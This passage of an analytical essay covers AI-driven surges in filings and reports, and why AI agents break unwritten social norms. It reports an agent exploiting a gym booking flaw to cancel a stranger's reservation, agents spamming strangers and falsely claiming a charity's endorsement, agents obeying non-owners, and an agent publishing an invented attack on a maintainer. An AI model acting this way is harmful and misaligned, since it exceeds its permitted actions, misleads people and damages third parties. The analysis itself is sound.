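The American evidence is stronger because researchers could examine individual cases. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without a lawyer accounted for about 11% of cases for years, but 16.8% by 2025. They filed about 23,000 suits in an average year before ChatGPT, and eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at 41,490. Each case also has more motions for a judge to decide, according to 404 Media's *People using AI to represent themselves in court are clogging the system*. In Schmitz and colleagues' terms, the flooding is both quantitative and qualitative.

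Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the study can't prove that AI caused the rise. But Shah and Levy found the rise in types of case that rely on formulaic documents, which chatbots write well, and not in more complex ones. If lawyers had become too expensive, for example, more people should have gone without one in complex cases too.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) measured how closely complaints resemble AI writing and set the threshold for flagging them using complaints from before chatbots. In the two categories of case he examined, the measure flagged a net 13.9% of later complaints written without a standard form. Across all civil cases, the self-represented share had risen by about half. If AI drafting caused that whole rise, about a third of recent self-represented complaints should be extra ones written with AI. The 13.9% and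 the one-third estimate cover different sets of cases, and a detector misses text that people have reworded. Still, the gap between them leaves room for other causes of the rise, including people who use a chatbot to learn that they can sue and then write the complaint themselves.

### Blaming the bots in Australia

In September 2025, Australia's government proposed a fee for freedom-of-information requests and a ban on anonymous ones. A minister, Mark Butler, defended the bill by saying that agencies were being flooded with anonymous requests and that "many of them we're sure are AI bot-generated". Startup Daily's *Why Albanese government claims that AI is behind a surge in FOI* (2025) argues that documents from the agency he was referring to contradict him. Johnson's *No bots about it, government can't even identify if an FoI request* (2025) reports that officials admitted in a Senate hearing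 a month later that they couldn't identify requests from bots or say whether there were any.

Slower processing could also explain the strain. IDM's *FOI System Costs Soar $A61 Million* cites a think tank's finding that agencies decided 21,000 requests in 2023–24, down from 34,000 in 2016–17. Each took 51 hours on average, compared with 13 in 2006–07. The regulator saw request numbers rising by 2024–25, according to OAIC's *Annual Report Vol 2 2024-25*, but agencies had slowed well before then.

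Schmitz and colleagues include these requests among their 84 cases because officials had blamed AI. This is a reason to treat the 69% as a measure of accusations, some from governments that want to charge a fee.

### Papers without number

Scientific publishing, like a benefits office, relies on effort to limit how much it receives. Researchers post papers on the server arXiv before peer review, and volunteer moderators check them. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit on how many papers one person could write, so moderators had to restrain only the few who went well beyond it. Monthly submissions then doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap.

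Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap may still have reduced submissions, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. October is also a day longer than September, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. But a cap of two affects only people who would have submitted three or more. It also applies only to the submitter, so co-authors in large groups can take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected.

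Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of the limit. In her view, AI removed a limit on how many papers people could submit, and arXiv has imposed a new one based on how many hours its volunteers can spare, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a mistaken rejection uses up half of an honest author's monthly allowance.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, chose a different kind of obstacle for its 2027 meeting. STOC limits each author to five papers, tells reviewers who the authors are and publishes every submission. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author appears on screen and explains the work. The organisers worried that AI now lets people solve important problems without understanding them, and that such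 people can't answer questions at a conference.

The video is a better filter than the cap because the effort it takes depends on the author. Someone who understands a proof can record a talk in an afternoon, while someone who only prompted a model must first learn the subject. It could still shut out a good mathematician who speaks badly, since reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. It also didn't keep the number of submissions down. STOC received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, but its public list has 1,665. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, although the rules don't require reviewers to watch any.

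### When the reports are true

The flood of security reports sent to curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, is unusually well documented. In September 2025 the project received three or four a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025). A team of seven assessed them, and each could take hours or days. The project paid rewards for genuine flaws, and some people were sending long, confident reports of flaws that a chatbot had made up. The share of reports that proved valid fell from more than 15% to less than 5%, according to the Russian-language *curl resumes accepting vulnerability reports after a month's break* (2026).

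Stenberg tried mild remedies first. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but LWN reports that people stopped admitting it after three or four submissions. He also banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day. Curl ended the rewards in January 2026.

Invented flaws had practically disappeared by spring, but reports kept coming, and most were now accurate. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that people had used AI in every one of the hundreds of reports from the few months leading up to October. Accurate reports were harder to deal with because the team could dismiss an invented flaw but had to investigate a real one to avoid leaving users exposed. The team closed the channel for all of July to rest. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026, about ten reports a day arrived during one bad week that month, roughly 20 times the rate of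 a year before.

Since 26 October, curl has therefore asked people to post all but the most serious reports publicly. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg admits that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers get a little more time to exploit a flaw. He hopes that outsiders will share the work. Many of the flaws are real but trivial, because AI models try combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use.

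Finding flaws has become far cheaper than checking them. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quotes an example from the firm Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, having an engineer review them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. When curl signed up for a free scanning service that Anthropic runs, it received a single automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of which the scan itself rated low in severity.

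Google had the older problem of invalid reports. On 1 October 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its reward programme for open-source software. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. People reporting to curl and to Google had access to the same AI models, but only Google was still paying. That fits the filing rule, since a large reward makes even a 1% chance of getting it worth a try. However, the two organisations may judge validity differently, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

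### Are the new claims worse than the old ones?

If AI mainly brings in hopeless claims, an office might reasonably try to deter them. The opposing view is that much of the surge is legitimate demand that paperwork had suppressed, which spared governments the expense of meeting it. Schmitz and colleagues note that reports rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, and a pothole reported through an app needs repair as much as any other. They add that some governments tolerate or deliberately keep burdens that stop people from claiming, and that Britain's benefits ministry bases its budgets on how many people have claimed in the past.

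Success rates should help show whether the new claims are weak, because weak claims would lower the average. In the United States, Levy told MLex in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that it is "still very, very, very rare" for people without a lawyer to win, so it is unclear whether they have gained real access to justice. But this low rate doesn't by itself show that the new claims are weak, because people without a lawyer rarely won before chatbots either, and they can lose a good case because they have no lawyer.

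In the German state of Saxony, claimants won 21.22% of the social court cases that judges decided in 2025, down from 23.35% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. New cases rose by 8.2%, according to its press release on rising caseloads. If decided cases had also grown by 8.2% and claimants had lost every extra one, the success rate would have fallen only to 21.6%, so something else must have contributed. The rate had already been falling since 2022, and many of the 2025 decisions concerned cases from before the surge.

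Curl's record is the best support for the opposing view, since the reports became more accurate as their number grew. The case for deterring people is much weaker when most of them are right. But the record also shows that even legitimate requests can overwhelm a channel, because staff still have to review them.

### Putting a price back on asking

Governments had responded in over half of the 84 cases, usually in small ways. They made requests harder in 14 cases and adopted AI tools in 21.

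A fee is the quickest way to restore the old filter, but it favours people with money, whereas the old filter favoured people with time and education. In the example of the €500 benefit, a fee of €55 brings the cost of filing back to €60, and people stop filing claims with less than a 12% chance of success. A claimant with an 80% chance has a claim worth €400 on average, but she can't file it if she has only €20 left until the end of the month. A richer neighbour with a 13% chance can. Before chatbots, she could have filed by giving up an evening.

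Refunding the fee to successful claimants helps a little. A refundable fee of €62.50 keeps the threshold at 12%, and someone with an 80% chance then loses €12.50 on average instead of €55, but she still has to find the €62.50 first. Exempting poor claimants would solve that, but their threshold would drop back to 1%, and they may be most of a welfare office's claimants. One advantage of fees over paperwork is that the money can pay for staff, but charging for welfare applications is illegal in many places.

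Rate limits don't affect honest users who ask only once, so they suit channels where a few senders cause most of the load. They would do little in a social court where thousands of people each file one claim. They also require a way to identify who is behind each request, such as digital identity for agents and their principals. Otherwise, senders will open new accounts, as curl's reporters did. Requiring people to appear in person is harder for software to get around, but it also keeps out those who are ill, live far away or can't leave work.

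More staff would protect everyone's access. If the office that receives 105 cases a week could clear 110 instead of 100, its backlog would stop growing and the average delay would be one working day. But hiring takes time and money, and the office would have to hire again if asking became even easier.

AI could also help the people who read the requests. Authorities already use it to sort public comments in Britain and to spot fake medical certificates in Brazil, usually for one step of the work. RadicalxChange's *Building the canals before the flood* describes a go-kart track that faced losing its lease. Its supporters used AI to send the local council 3,682 submissions, which the operator said would take staff 45 days to read. The submissions averaged 94 words each, and a model could quickly group those that made the same point. Courts are less free to use AI this way. The German judges'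 association NRV (2026) points out that judges must examine even AI-written arguments carefully, including invented ones, and many laws restrict automated decisions.

Offices can go further by redesigning the service. A form with short fields would prevent a 4,000-page letter, but it may also keep people from explaining an unusual case. Some offices could remove the need to apply by paying benefits automatically to everyone who qualifies, as TNO Vector's *When AI floods government services* suggests. That would reach people who never knew they could claim. But it would take years of work on laws and databases, and it would work only where the government already has the facts it needs to decide. A tax office may know that someone's income is low enough for a benefit, for example, but not how severe their back pain is.

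## Why do agents break rules that people leave unwritten?

Fees, monthly caps and shorter forms work because an institution can write them down and enforce them. Many of the rules that keep a queue or an inbox bearable have never been written down or enforced, such as not holding three restaurant tables for the same night or not crossing other members' names off a gym's waiting list. People mostly follow these rules without being told to, but agents sometimes break them.

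### What makes a rule a norm

A norm is a rule of conduct that people expect each other to follow, whether or not anyone has written it down. In an influential account, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), each norm applies to a particular type of situation. The norm exists in a group when enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it as long as they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others think they should follow it too. The second belief may include the fear of a sanction, such as a reproach.

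Someone in a queue waits his turn because the others are waiting and would object if he pushed in. If everybody rushed to the counter, he would probably rush too and feel little guilt. But he carries an umbrella in the rain whatever other people do or think.

An agent can go wrong at each part of this account:

- It does not know the norm. It has no idea that restaurants mind when a diner holds three tables.
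- It knows the norm but puts the task first. It can predict what people expect, but its choices don't depend on that.
- It applies the norm of the wrong setting. Many hotels offer free cancellation and expect guests to use it, and the agent treats a restaurant the same way.
- It treats what the software permits as what people permit. The booking page accepts a second and a third reservation, so the agent concludes that the restaurant doesn't mind.

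The restaurant sees the same three bookings in every case, but an observer who can question the agent and vary its task has more evidence about why it made them.

| Failure | A sign of it |
|---|---|
| Does not know the norm | Asked whether diners may hold three tables, the agent sees nothing wrong with it |
| Puts the task first | It says that restaurants mind, but still holds three tables when a single booking might fall through |
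| Applies the norm of the wrong setting | It defends the bookings with a rule that holds elsewhere, such as free cancellation at a hotel |
| Treats software permission as human permission | It books three tables on a website that accepts them, but would not ask a person on the phone for the same thing |

These signs are fallible, since an agent may answer a question about manners well and then behave badly, and one act can have two causes. They are still worth looking for, because telling an agent about a norm helps if it didn't know the norm but does little if it knew and broke it anyway.

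### Why nobody writes the whole list

Putting the unwritten rules into an agent's instructions can only partly solve the problem. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, explained why in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Economists have long known that contracts have gaps, because the parties can't foresee every circumstance, describing the ones they do foresee takes time, and a court can't verify some of the things they care about. The goals that people give to machines have gaps for much the same reasons.

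Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room with a vase in its path. Nobody told the robot that the vase matters, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract didn't mention the vase would still walk around it, because law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract. They conclude that AI systems need some way to draw on law and custom too.

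A rough calculation shows why a principal leaves so much out. Suppose a rule takes a minute to write down, and breaking it would cause an hour of trouble. For a single errand, the rule is worth writing down only if the agent would otherwise have more than a 1 in 60 chance of breaking it. If there are 1,000 such rules, and the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking each one, then none is worth writing down, but the agent has an almost 10% chance of breaking at least one. The agent's developer is in a better position because it can write a rule once for millions of errands, but it still can't foresee every rule or know which ones apply at a particular gym.

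Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, reproduces a message from a sender that introduced itself as an autonomous agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It listed three rules it had to obey, which covered borrowing its operator's identity, forging documents or defeating identity checks, and claiming to be human. Somebody had evidently thought about how such an agent might misbehave, but none of the rules covers writing to strangers. Schneier, a well-known security expert, adds that plenty of humans write to him in the same way.

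The robot in the 2018 example knew nothing about vases, whereas a language model has learned from a vast amount of text about queues, manners and favours. It should be able to supply many of the missing terms. If it still breaks them, ignorance is a less likely explanation than the other three.

### The Melbourne waiting list

In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported what other outlets called the country's first known autonomous cyberattack. It took place at a gym, which OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) places in Melbourne. The user, identified in the reports only as Andrew, ran one of Anthropic's Claude models through OpenClaw, an assistant program that lets a language model use websites, email and other services.

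According to Information Age, Andrew found booking his morning workouts a chore and asked an AI agent to do it. The agent found a way around the gym's limits and reserved classes far ahead of the normal booking period. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked the agent about moving up. The booking system did not properly check whether a user had the right to change someone else's reservation. The agent tested this flaw by changing the reservation of the person at the top of the list, then told Andrew that he was now third.

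Andrew asked the agent to reverse the change. "Bad news – I can't add them back," it replied. He later had it write to the software's provider to report the flaw.

Headlines about an agent that was only told to book a class leave out Andrew's second request, which was about moving up the waiting list. Nobody moves up unless someone ahead leaves or is overtaken, so that request already involved another person's place. Reports differ on what he said. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked the agent to move him up. In Sharma's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026) and TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), he asked whether it could. If it was a question, "only by removing somebody" would have been a complete answer. If it was an instruction, the agent did roughly what he asked in a way he hadn't imagined. A receptionist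 who heard either version would probably have promised to call if a place came free.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, saw it as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent finds a loophole that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with the user's intent. ASD (2026) also lists ambiguous instructions as one cause of such behaviour. The term describes the outcome well but doesn't show which of the four failures produced it.

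The most likely explanation is that the agent assumed people permitted whatever the software permitted. Its message to Andrew presented the missing check as the important discovery and the removal as a successful test. It later apologised, writing that it should have used a dry run, a trial that changes nothing. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* points out that it regretted its method but not the removal itself. An agent that knowingly wronged a stranger to complete its task might have mentioned the stranger or kept quiet about the removal, but this one volunteered everything to Andrew, the person best placed to object.

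It is also plausible that the agent applied the norms of the wrong setting. Tests and dry runs belong to software work, where people routinely try out suspected flaws, though normally with the owner's consent. We also can't rule out that the agent put the task first, since the removal did move Andrew up. To test this, someone with access to the same model could give it a system with the same flaw and no reason to use it. If the agent still removed a stranger just to see whether it could, it would look much less likely that it had put the task first in the original case.

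All of this rests on weak evidence. A model can write a plausible explanation of its own behaviour even when the explanation is false. The story and the messages come from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, and many readers doubted him for that reason. Neither Anthropic nor the software's developer had answered requests for comment when Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) appeared. The reports don't specify the exact model or include Andrew's standing instructions to it. The removal may never have happened, because agents sometimes report success wrongly. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and so has a product to defend, told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories usually refuse to do such things. If he is right, the case may reflect one model or setup more than agents in general.

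ASD advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to approve the agents' actions. The first part would not have helped Andrew, since booking a gym class is a very low-risk task. A rule that the agent must ask before doing anything that affects a third party or can't be undone would have been more useful, and would have required only one message from him. But the rule depends on the agent recognising such actions, and Andrew's agent described this one as a test.

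The gym's software provider can fix the problem more dependably by checking who is allowed to cancel a booking, since that check works however badly an agent behaves. But it can only enforce rules that software can express. It wouldn't stop an agent from emailing everyone ahead of Andrew in line every morning to ask for their place.

### 157 acts of kindness

The agents in the AI Village annoyed people without exploiting any flaw, since anyone can send an email. The project, run by the nonprofit Sage, gives AI agents their own computers and email accounts and sets them open-ended goals. On 22 December 2025, the organisers asked ten agents to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

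By Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts of kindness, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a day-by-day account summarised by an AI model. Many were thank-you emails to well-known programmers and researchers. The agents carefully checked that each email had gone out, but the account mentions only one confirmed positive response, from someone in the chair-caning business. So the agents ignored a written condition as well as an unwritten norm.

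One email went to Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go. It named the model that wrote it and carried a notice that he was dealing with an AI system, but Pike still responded with a furious public post. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed from the project's logs how an agent had found Pike's address in the public record of his work and spent several sessions writing and sending the message. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied to the email he received with the word "Stop."

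These agents seem to have applied a norm from the wrong setting. A programmer may be glad of a thank-you letter because few strangers would spend an evening writing one. Ten agents working through a list of famous names are sending bulk mail, which people judge by much harsher norms. The agents also treated any address they could find as one they were welcome to use. According to AI Digest, their technique for finding addresses worked even for programmers whose profiles hide them.

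After the complaints, the agents wrote a field guide to kindness based on consent, and GPT-5.1 observed that kindness nobody can decline is "just pressure with a smile". This shows that they could state the norm once somebody had objected, but it is weaker evidence that they could have stated it before the complaints.

The organisers misjudged the norm too. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told Willison that people reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted. In Bicchieri's account, a norm requires people to have settled beliefs about what others expect, and in 2025 few people had any about thank-you letters from machines. An agent can't look up a norm that is still forming, so it would have to ask or hold back.

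On 26 December, Binksmith told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. They switched to preparing contributions to other people's open-source projects, and 37 minutes later he had to forbid those as well. His first ban mentioned only email, but the unwritten norm behind it was not to take up the time of people who hadn't asked for anything. The agents then built a form on which people could request help, and asked for approval before launching it.

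Willison wants a stricter rule, under which only a human may decide to take up a stranger's time. That would protect people like Pike, but it would also stop an agent from choosing which restaurant to call about a table. A narrower version could let agents contact businesses that invite enquiries from the public but bar them from emailing private inboxes. Some businesses would still object, as Strauss did when a machine phoned his restaurant.

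### Driving between the cones

Driverless taxis are not AI agents in the sense used here, but they share the road with people, and regulators record their mistakes thoroughly. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding traffic back, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The state called the cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from its freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them. It said the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries.

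Road closures have signs, but a row of cones works only because drivers understand that the gaps are closed too, even where a car would fit through. As of May, seven Waymo cars had entered closed lanes by driving between the cones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In the report, Waymo says its software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the terms used above, the car either didn't recognise that the norm applied or recognised it and put another goal first. Waymo owns the cars and their data, but even its recall report doesn't separate the two causes.

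Waymo had updated every affected car by 29 June. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Five months later, California's regulator found that such corrections had not ended the problem. The corrections may still have made the problem rarer, since the number of incidents alone doesn't show how many closures the cars handled correctly.

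The same cars crash much less often than people do. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). The company claims an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,025. An independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

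The two records are compatible because crash rates average over millions of miles, and only a tiny share of those miles involve closures. A construction worker's safety behind the cones depends on how the cars drive in that tiny share. But the ban also makes passengers less safe if it moves them into cars driven by people and Waymo's advantage holds on freeways. These totals don't show whether it does.

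### Who goes first

When a driver and a pedestrian reach a crossing at the same time, they usually settle who goes first within seconds and without speaking. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the norms behind this and teach them to language models. They also compared the models directly with people.

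Yang and colleagues recruited 96 adults to play a simple computer game in which one player controls a car and the other a pedestrian. A round lasted about six seconds. Each player began with 50 points, lost points for every change of speed, and gained 50 for crossing first. A collision erased both players' scores and then deducted 100 points from the driver and 150 from the pedestrian. Players didn't know who their partners were. The researchers recorded 3,456 rounds between two people and compared the ones that went well with those that went badly.

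They found three differences. In good rounds, the outcome became predictable early. They measured predictability using entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the *p*s are the chances of the three possible outcomes (car first, pedestrian first or collision). Entropy falls from 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely to 0.57 bits when one has a 90% chance and the others 5% each.

The players in good rounds also took complementary roles. Yang and colleagues described each player by an angle, from 0° for caring only about their own progress to 90° for caring only about the other player's. In good rounds, the two angles soon added up to about 90°. Both players were pressing ahead if the sum was lower and giving way if it was higher.

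Finally, good players usually let the side with the better claim, or relative advantage, go first. This advantage came partly from starting closer to the crossing or moving faster, and partly from having less to lose in a collision. From equal starting positions, the car went first more often.

Yang and colleagues then put five small, fast language models into moments from the recorded rounds and estimated what would happen next. Without guidance, three of the models had a higher collision risk than people but went first no more often. A fourth took more risks and went first more often, while GPT-5.4-Mini was safer than people but too cautious. Telling the models to work out the other player's intentions hardly helped, and telling them to avoid risk made all five too cautious. When the prompt spelled out the three principles, three models had a lower collision risk than people and went first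 about as often.

Language models respond too slowly for a six-second round, so for the test with real people, Yang and colleagues trained small, fast models to copy the decisions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the five models. When these small models played against people using the norms, the two players' combined score was almost four times as high as without guidance, and 43% higher than when two people played each other. The human partners also scored more than they did with any other version.

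Learning the norms improved coordination with real people, but the fourfold gain exaggerates how much the norms contributed. A version simply told to avoid risk came within 12% of the norm-guided one and beat human pairs by about 28%. The scoring strongly rewards caution, because a collision gives the pair a score of −250 and the most they can earn together is 150. The 12% gap is therefore a better estimate of what the norms added beyond caution. The human pairs also came from the original recordings, so the norm-guided version's 43% lead over them compares different sets of players.

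Relative advantage mattered most when two copies of the same model met. Copies that didn't take it into account scored worse because nothing determined which of them should yield. Imitating human behaviour was also a poor substitute for spelling out the principles. Models trained only on the best human rounds did worse than models trained on a wider mix, probably because their training data had no examples of people recovering from a bad start.

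Doing the same for waiting lists and thank-you letters would be much harder. Yang and colleagues could sort thousands of rounds by score, but there is no score for how a stranger feels about an email. Their models also had to learn a norm that both players wanted to follow, since neither gains from a crash. In the waiting-list case, Andrew gained from the removal and only the person at the top of the list lost.

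### When people misread agents

People also misread agents, because they interpret messages by norms that assume a human sender. A letter that discusses someone's work in detail used to show that the sender had spent time on it. The word "emergency" implied that something was badly wrong, and "we'll take the table" implied that somebody would turn up. People could rely on these signals because sending them took effort or put the sender's reputation at risk, but an agent can send them without doing either.

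The philosopher Henry Shevlin received an email from an agent about one of his recent papers, according to Fast Company, saying that his work addressed "questions I actually face". The agent had introduced itself as a language model, and Shevlin didn't doubt it, but he was still surprised by how sophisticated the message was. Most of a month later, a Stanford student, Alexander Yue, said he had created the agent. Until then, Shevlin couldn't know whether any person had meant to write to him. An agent may also claim outright to live a human life, as one did in Anthropic's Project Deal.

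A message can suggest that the sender took more care than they did. In an account Willison quotes, an AI system that manages a café applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit. It included a sketch of the street, which it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. When it made mistakes with orders, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". A supplier who gets enough of these emails will learn to ignore them, even when a person sends one about a real emergency.

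In autumn 2025, agents in the AI Village built a tool that helps people check whether they qualify for benefits, and asked charities to adopt it. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, politely turned them down twice. One agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had read and reviewed the tool, and told the others that this was "social proof". In later emails to other organisations, the agents wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it around the world.

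The agents had read too much into ordinary courtesy, and anyone who received the later emails could easily have believed their confident endorsement. Few people received them, because the agents had invented most of the addresses for the about 300 emails they tried to send in two weeks for this and another project. The models are also a year old, and even then one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote seven accurate emails.

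Agents can also misjudge who has authority over them. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies, describes agents that obeyed people other than their owners and repeatedly misrepresented human intent and authority. One agent disabled its entire email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. Anyone who receives a promise from such an agent can't assume that the agent's owner approved it or has even seen it.

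Telling people that they are dealing with an AI doesn't solve this, since Pike and Shevlin both knew they were. An agent's message could also name its principal and state what the agent may agree to, such as a table for four with a deposit of up to €40. The restaurant would then know whom to hold to the booking, but a careless agent could get the limit wrong. The restaurant could instead ask the diner to confirm by text. It would then have a promise from a person but would lose the customers who never see the text.

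## Do the sanctions that restrain people restrain agents?

If a diner breaks her promise to turn up, the restaurant's owner can keep her deposit, turn her away next time or warn other owners about her. These are sanctions, the penalties people impose on someone for breaking a norm. They include refusal, reporting, exclusion and loss of reputation.

A sanction usually changes behaviour only if the offender has a lasting identity, remembers the penalty when they next face the same choice, and has something to lose. The lasting identity is needed so that the penalty falls on whoever earned it. The diner has a name, a memory and a favourite restaurant. Her agent may have none of these, so the sanction's effect depends largely on whether the penalty reaches her.

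### When the penalty reaches the principal

Refusal is the sanction that depends least on an agent's identity or memory. If a restaurant turns an agent away, the agent doesn't get the table. But a refusal blocks only one attempt, and a person is more likely than an agent to stop there, out of embarrassment or because trying again takes time. If each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, someone who gives up after two succeeds about 10% of the time, while an agent that tries 20 times succeeds 64% of the time. The principal restrains the agent if she has to pay for each attempt or has told it to accept a refusal.

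Reporting works only if the person who receives the report can find the offender and do something about it. In a Google DeepMind study described by tbreak, a way of faking mathematical proofs spread through a group of agents. About 24% of them audited the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they couldn't stop it because they had no means of enforcement. A complaint about a consumer agent is more effective if it identifies a customer's account.

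The effect of excluding an agent depends on whose account it uses. The Instinct user whom eBay locked out lost access to his own account, which gave him a good reason to supervise his agent. An agent with its own email address can open another account. This is an argument for having agents sign in as their users, because the user then risks losing an account in their own name, though the site may not know who is acting.

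Loss of reputation works only if all three conditions hold and other people remember the offence. If restaurants learn that calls from a particular product waste their time, they may hang up on everyone who uses it. That would be unfair to careful users, but it would give the company behind the product a strong reason to fix it. One correction could change the behaviour of every copy. A private individual who runs an agent under a false name has no product reputation to protect.

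### An agent takes revenge

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh after he turned it down. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) describes the incident. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. After a surge of poor contributions from coding agents, the project required a human who understood the changes to take part in any new submission.

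An agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw like the one in the Melbourne gym case, submitted a small change to make the library faster. Shambaugh had reserved that task for beginners. He says he had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it, because he wanted newcomers to learn from it. He closed the request with a short note that the task was for human contributors.

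According to DeepakNess's *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*, about half an hour later the agent posted a link to an article it had written about Shambaugh. In it, the agent accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". It had searched his past work for signs of hypocrisy and presented invented details as facts. In a second post, it listed "Fight back" among the lessons it had learned.

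The refusal kept the code out of matplotlib. But the agent had used a sanction against Shambaugh, and it could hurt him because he has a real name that future employers may look up. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. He spent hours that day writing a reply.

Shambaugh had no comparable way to hurt the agent. The news site Ars Technica, by contrast, had a reputation to lose when its article about the affair included quotations from him that an AI tool had made up. Ars withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. More than 1,300 readers commented on the site's statement. The Shamblog describes this as reputation working properly, since a news site that loses its readers' trust has lost a great deal. The agent also published an apology, but nobody could tell whose reputation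 should suffer for its attack.

The agent's operator could have restrained it. The Decoder reports that the operator came forward anonymously, called the project a "social experiment", and denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. In the statement that The Shamblog reproduces, the operator describes usually replying "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent reported comments on its work. After the attack drew criticism, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days.

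The agent did have a form of memory, since it started each session by reading a set of files. The one describing its personality included instructions not to stand down or let anyone "bully or intimidate" it, which would have encouraged it to treat a refusal as something to resist. Remembering a penalty doesn't help much if an agent's instructions encourage it to draw the wrong lesson. The same file also included a written norm against being an asshole.

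We can't be sure that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh puts the chance that it did at 75%, with a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This strongly suggests that software was running the account, but the operator could still have sent it a message. The operator's statement can't be checked, and the operator has an obvious reason to play down their role. If the operator did order the attack, the agent gave them a way to avoid consequences that a person would normally face.

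An operator can shut an agent down, although according to a later comment from this agent's account, operators can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, soon went quiet.

### Agents that report their rivals

Shambaugh had no referee to appeal to. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated three settings in which agents could report each other and a platform could remove offenders:

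- In the marketing setting, each agent advertised a product on social media, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourite posts.
- In the chatbot setting, pairs of agents answered the same request, and five simulated users chose the better answer.
- In the fishing setting, agents shared a lake of 3,000 fish. Each could catch up to 100 a round, and the fishery closed for everyone if the stock fell too low.

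Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds. Half the agents were good and half were bad. They operated under written norms adapted from real policies, such as Meta's advertising rules. An agent that was removed earned nothing more.

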